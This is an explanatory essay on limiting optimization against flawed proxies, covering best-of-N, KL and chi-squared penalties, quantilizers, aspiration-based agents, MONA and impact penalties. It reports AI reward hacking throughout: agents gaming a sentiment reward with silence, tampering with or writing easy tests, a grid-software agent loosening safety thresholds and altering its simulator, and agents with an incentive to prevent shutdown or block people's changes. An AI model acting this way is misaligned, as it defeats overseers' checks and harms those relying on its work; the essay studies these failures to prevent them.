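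In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain why drawing more answers first helps and then hurts. A larger number of draws, *N*, makes it more likely that one answer is very good, but the possible loss from the reward model's mistakes grows with √*N* times its typical error on the base model's answers. When they drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and selected with a weak reward model, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell by 5.6% relative to the base model. With the largest of their four reward models, accuracy rose by 13.1%, so a better reward model helped far more here than a smaller *N* would have.

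More recent measurements show the same decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-*n* with a small Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems. It also tested a correction called caution, which trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error on a new answer indicates how unusual that answer is, and caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the answer's score.

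| Problems | Reward model: peak, then at *n* = 512 | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution clearly helps, even though the small network had seen only GSM8K problems. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was probably close to useless on those sets, and a designer who knew that wouldn't optimize for its score.

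### KL and chi-squared penalties

Training changes the model's probabilities directly, so no number of draws limits it. Developers can instead subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the base model and π the trained one, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

and training maximizes the expected score minus β times this amount. For each answer *y*, the ratio π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) tells how many times more likely training has made it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the trained model gives, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

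The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) · π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) − 1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it this way, while Huang and colleagues use half this amount.

A quantilizer's KL and chi-squared divergences from its base distribution are easy to compute, because everything it does is 1/*q* times as likely as under that distribution. The KL divergence is ln(1/*q*) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/*q* − 1. With *q* = e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.67%, the probability ratio is 148.4, the KL divergence is 5 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 147.4. These three numbers describe the same quantilizer, but they permit very different behavior when used as limits on another system.

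### An event with a probability of one in a million

If the base model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, training with a ratio limit of 148.4 can raise that rate to at most 148.4 in a million, or about 0.015%.

A chi-squared limit allows a higher probability of disaster. Raising that probability to *p* adds the least divergence when the probabilities of all other outcomes shrink by the same factor. The divergence is then (*p* − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)), so with ε = 10<sup>−6</sup>, a limit of 147.4 allows *p* to reach about √(147.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>), or 1.2%.

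For KL divergence, the same change costs

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)).

At *p* = 0.41 the first term is 0.41 × 12.92 = 5.30 and the second is −0.31, so the total is 4.99 nats. A limit of 5 nats therefore lets the disaster happen in about 41% of tasks.

| Limit | Cap, if the base probability is one in a million | Cap, if it is one in a trillion | Highest expected loss from a one-in-a-million disaster costing $1 billion |
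|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 5 nats | 41% | 20% | $410 million |
| Chi-squared divergence of 147.4 | 1.2% | 0.0012% | $12 million |
| Ratio of 148.4 (quantilizer) | 0.015% | 0.000000015% | $148,000 |

Under the base model, the expected loss in the last column is $1,000.

KL divergence protects poorly because it is an average of logarithms. At 41%, the disaster is 410,000 times as likely as in the base model, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 12.9, and the other 59% of tasks add nothing to the divergence. A trained model can therefore behave normally most of the time and use nearly all of its allowed divergence on one very unusual act. The logarithm also grows so slowly that making the disaster a million times rarer in the base model only halves the highest probability of disaster the limit allows. Chi-squared divergence is an average too, but a ratio in the hundreds of thousands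 dominates it. A ratio limit applies to every action separately, so a model can't offset an unusual act by behaving normally on other tasks.

A chi-squared limit bounds the expected hidden cost by √((1 + χ²) × the base model's mean squared cost), whereas the quantilizer's 1/*q* bound uses the mean cost. Squaring gives even more weight to the rare, enormous losses that already make the mean hard to estimate. The quantilizer's guarantee requires only that hidden costs have a finite average, though one reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that it fails unless they have an upper limit.

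These caps show what a limit permits, and training will go that far only if the proxy rewards it. When a developer sets a penalty rather than a hard limit, the result also depends on the scores. At the optimum, a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the score and β sets the penalty's strength. With a chi-squared penalty, the factor grows only linearly with the score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely, while the chi-squared penalty in Huang and colleagues' form can make it at most 11 times as likely. The same β doesn't give both penalties the same strength, so this comparison shows only how fast the factors grow. When scores are bounded, a chi-squared penalty also works as a fairly tight ratio limit.

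If the score is unbounded, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which Khalaf and colleagues cite as showing that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose one answer in *s*² is overrated by at least *s*. One answer in 10<sup>24</sup> is then overrated by at least a trillion. A model that gives such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by a billion with a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats, while its real quality hardly changes. If only one answer in e<sup>*s*</sup> were overrated by at least *s*, the same change would raise the average score by about 0.06.

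In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose adjusting the limit to each prompt. Their method estimates the tail of the scores from the sampled answers and moves between KL-like and chi-squared-like selection accordingly. Their scores have a maximum, and they use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers come close to that maximum. The method uses only the proxy's scores, so it can detect that many are high but cannot identify which of those are mistaken.

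### When the base model only imitates people

All of these limits compare the trained system with the base model, which only approximates the people whose behaviour designers trust. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit can fail because of this gap, even if those people would never do anything dangerous.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator trained on their behavior gives it a small probability because it can't rule the action out. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Safety depends on the system's divergence from the people, which training the imitator doesn't constrain, because that training only makes the people's divergence from the imitator small.

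Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any program that predicts people well, a second program can match it until some event that has never happened before, then switch to maximizing the reward. Both fit the data equally well, because no data come from after the event. The second program needs only Δ extra bits, to describe the event and the reward-maximizing search, so the imitator must give it at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the second program for a total penalty of about Δ bits, however long it goes on maximizing. If Δ = 20, the penalty is about 14 nats.

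More data about people helps little. As the data grows to include more simple events, the simplest event still missing from it takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Their argument does not establish how large Δ is for a real system. A program that plans competently in the real world might be long, in which case a tight limit on the total divergence over the agent's lifetime could still rule it out.

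Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received more reward for student replies that a sentiment classifier judged more positive. It had a fixed KL budget, measured against Mixtral as the base model, of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty per token, but it was either too weak once the agent found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing.

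The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and silence leaves room for many such replies. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for even more rewards.

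GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student this way. They ran only three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing plans tend to be simple, because the simple strategy of staying silent is specific to this reward.

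A ratio limit would not have solved the problem, because the mistake is in the base distribution. If the base model falls silent in one conversation in 22,000 and silence scores highest, a quantilizer over whole conversations with *q* = e<sup>−10</sup> (about 1 in 22,000) could choose silence every time.

The total budget also deserves more attention than the rate per token. Ten nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 nats per token, which seems strict, but at that rate an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has a budget of about 3,900 nats, enough for a switching program of about 5,600 bits.

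As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and approximating it well is an open problem.

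### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

In RLHF, the penalty for departing from the base policy usually compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes to show how this can miss harm. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time takes similar actions, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They propose comparing occupancy measures instead, which are the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The two comparisons give the same result for a chatbot that answers one prompt, but they can differ widely for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

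Their guarantee requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Let *r* be that correlation. Measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and let χ² be the divergence between the two occupancy measures. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. A designer can estimate every term in it except *r* without access to the true reward.

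The storage bill is a single decision, so the formula applies to it directly. If the company has removed the engineer's permission to delete the backup volume, the saving and the true value have a correlation of 0.73. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 improves the saving by 0.89 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 0.98, so the formula guarantees that the company gains at least $36 compared with imitation, and the actual gain is $106.

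With E still available, the correlation is −0.34 and the guarantee doesn't apply. The engineer takes E only once in a hundred jobs, but its loss is so much larger than everything else that it makes the correlation negative. A designer who estimates *r* from past jobs that happen not to include E would trust a guarantee that doesn't hold. Assuming a positive correlation therefore excludes some of the rare disasters that the limit is supposed to control.

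Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, each with a flawed proxy:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and unrestricted agents blocked motorway on-ramps so that the other cars could go faster.
- In pandemic mitigation, it left out the political cost of decisions.
- In glucose monitoring, it put too much weight on the price of insulin.
- In RLHF, it was a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the truth.
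- In a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, it also rewarded standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looked watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
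| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained | 8.54 |

The numbers are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better. Without a penalty, every agent scored far below the base policy. Penalizing visits beat penalizing actions in all four environments where the comparison makes a difference. For glucose, penalizing visits instead of actions gained about 25,000 points with a KL penalty, and then switching from KL to chi-squared gained only 1,300. When only actions were penalized, chi-squared was no better than KL in three of the five environments. The choice between visits and actions therefore seems to matter more than the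 choice of divergence, except in the tomato grid.

The RLHF result is weak evidence for chi-squared, since the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The table also shows each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Chi-squared penalties on visits did tend to work over a wider range of strengths, which helps when designers can't check their choice of strength against the true reward.

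These penalties are harder to compute than a penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's and estimated the ratio from its output. That network has little data from states the base policy rarely visits, so its estimates are probably least accurate for the rarest events.

### Training against a pass-or-fail check

Much recent training computes the reward with a program instead of a reward model. The program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers currently write the training objective both with and without a KL penalty. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) subtracts a penalty for divergence from a fixed reference model, while *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*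 (2026) states the objective as expected reward alone.

Research papers like these don't establish what large developers do in their training runs. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a base model, but that may have changed. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers of frontier models widely used best-of-*n* and similar methods in the training that follows pretraining.

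With a pass-or-fail reward, a KL penalty is safer than the one-in-a-million calculation suggests. At the optimum, every passing answer becomes more likely by the same factor, which is at most 1/*p* if the base model passes with probability *p*. As the penalty weakens, the trained model approaches a quantilizer with *q* = *p*, which draws from the base model's passing answers in their original proportions.

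Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly in 0.9% of attempts and passes by tampering with the tests in another 0.1%. After training with a KL penalty, 90% of its passes are still honest at the optimum, however weak the penalty is. Without the penalty, a model that always solves the task honestly and one that always tampers get the same reward. Training starts from the base model, and the trained model may stay close to it anyway, but the objective doesn't require this.

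## Stopping at a result that is good enough

Quantilizers and KL penalties still favour high scores but limit how far a system may depart from ordinary behaviour to get them. A designer can instead change the target so that the system stops at a result that is good enough, or shorten the period over which it plans.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting any option that meets a fixed standard instead of looking for the best one. In the storage bill example, a satisficer with a threshold of $300 rejects compressing the logs (A) and accepts every other option. It may therefore choose archiving cold files (B), which leaves the company $300 better off, or deleting the backup volume (E), which leaves it $9,100 worse off. A maximizer would also meet the threshold, because it would choose E, which exceeds it by the most.

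What a satisficer does therefore depends on a second rule, for choosing among the acceptable actions.

| Rule for choosing among B, C, D and E | Chance of E | Expected saving | Expected hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest saving | 100% | $900 | $10,000 | −$9,100 |
| Equal chances | 25% | $550 | $2,625 | −$2,075 |
| In proportion to the engineer's habits | 2% | $366 | $240 | $126 |
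| The engineer's most common choice | 0% | $300 | $0 | $300 |

The third rule is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5. The last rule does best only because all the harm here comes from rare actions.

A satisficer can become a maximizer again when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the saving from each action varies normally around its average, with a standard deviation of $100. Archiving then saves at least $300 only half the time, while deleting the backup volume almost always does. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible of saving $300 will therefore delete the backup volume. The designer could instead ask for a chance of success between 80% and 90%. Of the available actions, only C, deleting duplicates after a snapshot, falls in that range, at 84%.

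That request works because it has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Similarly, accepting only savings between $250 and $450 leaves just B and C. This protects the company only because the harmful actions also save the most, since a harmful action that saved $350 would also fall within the range.

### Aspiration-based agents

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that receive a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, instead of something to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm that guarantees that the expected total over the whole task falls within the range, if the range is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

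An agent can meet a target for the expected result and still sometimes take very harmful actions. If it must save $300 on average, it could compress the logs three times in four and delete the backup volume the fourth time. That averages exactly $300 in savings, but the company loses $2,200 per job. *Aspiration-based designs 2*, a forum post on the basic algorithm, gives the example of an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global mean temperature. It could meet its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect with the right probabilities.

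To avoid this, the agent looks for intermediate actions and carries its target forward from one decision to the next. It first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action. It then picks one action that meets or falls short of the target and another that meets or exceeds it, and chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that make the expected total match the target.

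The post's example is a shopping trip in two steps. The agent first chooses whether to walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Walking always works, while public transport gets it there in time with a probability of 2/3. At the market, it can buy three apples or six. The expected number of apples is therefore 3 to 6 if it walks, 2 to 4 if it takes public transport, and 0 if it stays at home. The target is an expected 2.5 apples.

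Suppose the agent is choosing between staying at home and walking to the market. The closest that walking can get it to its target is three apples, so it walks with a probability of 5/6. If it walks, its target at the market is three apples, so it buys three and never six.

If the agent considers public transport instead of walking, it can reach an average of 2.5 apples without sometimes staying at home. It arrives at the market only two times in three, so always buying three apples would average 2 and always buying six would average 4. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so at the market the agent aims for an average a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It does this by buying three apples with a probability of 3/4 and six with a probability of 1/4. Including the trips on which it doesn't arrive, the average is 2.5.

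How the agent updates its target affects how much the results vary. Suppose it can buy zero or one apple a day for two days, and wants one in total. If it rescales the target at each choice to the same relative position in the range of totals still possible, here the midpoint, it tosses a coin on both days and ends up with zero, one or two apples, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If it keeps the target of one apple whenever that is still reachable, it buys exactly one.

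A range gives the agent more freedom than a single target. The agent can pick any action first and, if that action would take the average out of the range, mix in a second action that pulls the average back. It makes the first action as likely as the range allows. With a range of $250 to $450 in the storage example, an agent that picks C always takes C. An agent that picks E can offset it with A and still delete the backup volume 44% of the time. The range alone does not make the agent safe, so safety has to come from the rule for picking the first action.

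### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Dima and colleagues suggest several measures to guide this choice, and impact measures could serve too. One of theirs, disordering potential, is the most unpredictability the agent could cause from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. They measure this by the Shannon entropy *H* of the future, which they compute backwards from the end of the task:

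*H*(*s*) = ln Σ exp *H*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the available actions. If every action ends the task with a certain result, a state with five actions scores ln 5, or 1.6, and one with two actions scores 0.7. An agent that avoids high scores tends to stay out of positions from which it could do many different things.

Another measure is how far the system departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures outright, because hard optimization would exploit the measures' flaws too. They propose instead making actions with worse scores less likely.

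In the storage example, suppose the range is $250 to $450 and the agent measures departure from the engineer's habits, at a strength that makes the probability of its first picking an action proportional to the square of her probability of picking it. It applies the same rule when it picks the offsetting action. The agent then deletes the backup volume in about 0.06% of jobs. The expected saving is $273 and the expected hidden cost is $15, so the company's expected gain is $258, about twice as much as from the best quantilizer.

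The aspiration-based agent has a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer. It deletes duplicates 38% of the time, 2.5 times as often as the engineer does. If that action caused all of the hidden harm, the company would lose $32 per job on average, whereas a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 gains at least $126 whichever actions cause the harm. In this example, though, the aspiration-based agent does better because it treats rare actions as suspect, and the rare actions are the harmful ones.

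A designer can also set aspirations for several quantities at once, without combining them into a single score. Dima and colleagues describe a request for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The quantities can also be probabilities of events. The storage company could require that the chance of deleting anything without a snapshot stay below 1%. That would control D and E directly, but the designer must think of the event in advance.

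Dima and colleagues prove their guarantee for a finite world that the agent knows and in which it can never return to an earlier state. They report only preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can replace the exact calculation, and only for a single quantity. With a single quantity, the agent has to compute the plans that would minimize and maximize the total to know what range is possible, though it doesn't carry out the maximizing plan.

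### Modest goals and conflict with people

Critics object that maximization isn't the real problem. An agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips may still expect people to interfere, and the surest way to get its paperclips may be to make interference impossible. Even a modest goal could lead an agent to do this if the goal conflicts with what people want.

Researchers who work on aspiration-based agents accept that conflicting goals are a separate and serious problem, and they present their design as one necessary ingredient of safety. They want an agent to refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and for the most powerful systems they would consider having people approve each plan. They also propose using a measure of the agent's power or resources as a safety criterion. They would set the required chance of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to remove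 every last risk.

How low the aspiration must be depends on how likely people are to intervene. If there is a 20% chance that people will shut the agent down, the agent can't meet an aspiration of a 90% chance of success without making a shutdown less likely. An aspiration of 70% would leave room for people to intervene. The designer therefore has to estimate how often people will want to stop the agent, and update the estimate as that changes.

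### Optimizing as hard as the proxy deserves

An aspiration is a number that someone has to choose. The argument for soft optimization, in the narrower sense used here, is that the agent should have information about how reliable its proxy is and optimize only as hard as that reliability allows.

The agent starts with a probability distribution over the true value of each plan. The designer tests this distribution on ordinary behaviour to get an upper limit on its average error, measured by how little probability it assigned to the values that turned out to be true. If the agent then makes some plans up to 1/*q* times as likely as before, the error can grow by about the same factor. The agent considers every set of true values consistent with this larger error, and chooses the mixture of plans with the best result in the worst case.

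If the designer knows only the average size of the proxy's errors, the best mixture is a quantilizer, and the measured error determines *q*. If the agent also knows which estimates are less certain, a soft optimizer can leave out top-ranked plans whose estimates are too uncertain, whereas a quantilizer would keep them.

A crude version for the storage bill subtracts an allowance for unfamiliarity from each action's saving. Suppose that in 100 recorded jobs the engineer took action A 50 times, B 30 times, C 15 times, D 4 times and E once, and that the allowance for each action is $1,000 divided by the square root of its count. A then scores −$41, B $117, C $142, D $100 and E −$100. The agent picks C, the best action, without knowing anything about hidden costs.

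This works only if uncertainty is highest where the proxy is wrong. A neural network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar plans, and the test on ordinary behaviour can miss the rarest harmful actions. A more general criticism is that nearly any penalty for leaving a base policy is optimal against some worst case. So even after proving that a rule is optimal in this sense, the designer has to argue that the worst case it guards against is the relevant one.

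### Planning only one step ahead

Agents can learn harmful strategies that take several steps because training rewards early steps for what they make possible later. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that removes this incentive, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action seems for the future.

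Suppose the storage agent first labels volumes as used or unused and then deletes the unused ones. Labelling every volume as unused leads to the largest saving in the second step, so ordinary training reinforces false labels. MONA rewards the labelling step based only on the overseer's approval, not the later saving. The overseer doesn't have to work out what the agent could do with false labels, as long as it doesn't prefer them to accurate ones.

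Farquhar and colleagues tested this on test-driven coding, in which a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In ordinary training, the reward depended on whether the program passed the model's own tests, and the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Its reward rose while the programs became less likely to be correct. The model did not learn to write easy tests with MONA, which gave it approval for the quality of its tests and no benefit from making its later work easier.

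MONA doesn't limit how hard the agent optimizes within a step. If one command deletes the backup volume and saves $900, an agent trained with MONA has as much reason to run it as any other agent. The protection also depends on how the overseer judges actions. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out and then approves whatever led to high scores, the approval again rewards the agent for later outcomes. An overseer who judges in advance may reject good plans that are hard to understand, and the agent then won't learn them. How much performance is lost depends on how well the overseer can predict which steps will be useful.

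### Between too little pressure and too much

That drawback matters because much of the appeal of advanced AI is that it might find solutions people don't understand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. With such an objective, a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The paper argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe, and that the right limit on its capability can make it both safe and useful.

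One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This increases both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

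In the model, an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes achieves little, good or bad. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and stays down. Marklund and colleagues call the best average result of such an agent the contemporary value, *V*₀. An agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward does much worse, because it rearranges the world for a purpose unrelated to anyone's wishes. The best average result in this case is the primordial value. A catastrophe is a result below a threshold *V*† between these two values.

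The first theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that a proxy must contain if an agent that maximizes it is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*†‖*v*).

Here *p* is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, *v* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and *D* is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with these probabilities of heads. The factor 1/*p* appears because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the designer must identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can likely reach at least one.

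Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But these numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. With *V*† = 0.5, *v* = 0.001 and *p* = one in a million, the minimum requirement is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or each one is extraordinarily hard to reach.

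The theorem also assumes that an agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes with identical values, so that *p* refers to reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* could stay tiny if similar outcomes are available in the same circumstances. But a single broad group that a capable agent can nearly always reach would weaken the bound. If "the grid keeps running normally" were such a group, reachable 90% of the time, the minimum in the example above would fall to between four and five bits. Specifying a safe objective might still be hard, but the theorem would no longer show that it is.

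The claim about a useful middle, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, uses a KL penalty much like the one in RLHF. The agent starts from the best policies available without any information and maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from those policies.

The number λ is the optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero will make the agent do better than *V*₀. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies turn out better than others, and that there are finitely many policies and outcomes. It doesn't give a method for finding the proxy or λ, or say how large the improvement will be.

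The storage bill shows that what holds for some proxy may not hold for the proxy at hand. If we start from the engineer's habits with E removed and measure savings in dollars, moderate pressure helps, and the net value rises from $206 at λ = 0 to about $248 at λ = 0.0055. As λ grows further, the net value falls towards $100 because the agent eventually always chooses D. With E available, any pressure lowers the net value, which drops from $113 to $39 at only λ = 0.001.

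The example also conflicts with the idea that incompetent agents are safe. Marklund and colleagues point out that a coding agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. That is true where people review changes, but an agent with permission to delete a database can do so with one command, which takes little competence to issue.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization becomes harmful. Designers can't state their goals exactly, and training doesn't produce a system that fully satisfies even the stated goal, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all limited. Maier and colleagues see no way to tell harmless gaps from those that lead to disaster under optimization pressure unless someone can describe the gaps mathematically, and they call for a principled limit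 on the optimization of general-purpose systems.

The claim seems too strong for common failures, which show up in a sample of true scores, but it is much more convincing for rare ones. To allow for rare failures, the designer has to stop optimizing well before the apparent peak, and so gives up some performance that would probably have been harmless.

Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that making optimization uniformly weaker sacrifices too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. The storage company would have some reason to agree. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 saves $366 instead of the $900 that a maximizer saves, and the company sees the difference on every bill but never sees the losses it avoided. If it could see those losses, it would reach the opposite conclusion, so the judgment depends on how likely and how severe the hidden failures are.

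DeepMind's objection applies most strongly to limits that weaken every decision equally. Only 5% of the engineer's actions are harmful, but a uniform limit also holds her back on the other 95%. MONA is more selective because it only stops the agent from optimizing across steps. A check on irreversible actions could be more selective still, because such actions were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls.

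## Measuring how much an action changes

An impact penalty lets an agent search as hard as it can but charges it for changing things. At each step the agent receives

*r*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) − β · *d*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *s*′<sub>*t*+1</sub>),

where *r* is the proxy reward, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the state the action leads to, and *s*′<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the baseline, the state to compare it with. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues split the penalty into a baseline and a measure because each can go wrong in its own way.

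A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. Unlike a ban on irreversible actions, it can let an agent break eggs to make an omelette and still lead it to walk around a vase rather than break it.

### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the condition of the world when the agent began. It works well if nothing else in the world changes. Otherwise, the agent is also penalized for changes other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Researchers call this behavior interference. In the storage example, if a colleague deliberately deletes an old project while the agent is at work, the deletion moves the world away from the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by blocking it.

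With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. The colleague's deletion happens in both cases, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But the agent keeps being penalized for its own useful work as long as the results last. If it earns its reward when it archives the cold files, it can then avoid further penalties by moving them all back, which is called offsetting.

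*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Under this stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for an action once, when it takes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent sets a rule that deletes files after thirty days. Right after it does so, every file is still there. By the time the files are deleted, the rule is already part of the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for their loss.

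The usual remedy is for the agent to simulate what would happen if it did nothing more, starting once from the state after the action and once from the state after doing nothing, and to compare the two futures. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this misjudges any action that needs a follow-up. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the simulation assumes it does nothing after leaving the ground. An agent that takes a database offline for a minute of maintenance would be penalized as if it never brought the database back.

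Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone has to work one out for each task.

### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea an early formal treatment. Their agent maximizes

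*U* = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* is its goal, *R* measures its impact and μ is the size of the penalty. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* is the event that the signal gets through.

Physically, everything the AI does changes the world, if only by moving atoms around. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a very large number of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is a complete list of their values, one definition of impact is

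*R* = max<sub>*V*</sub> |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | not *X*)|.

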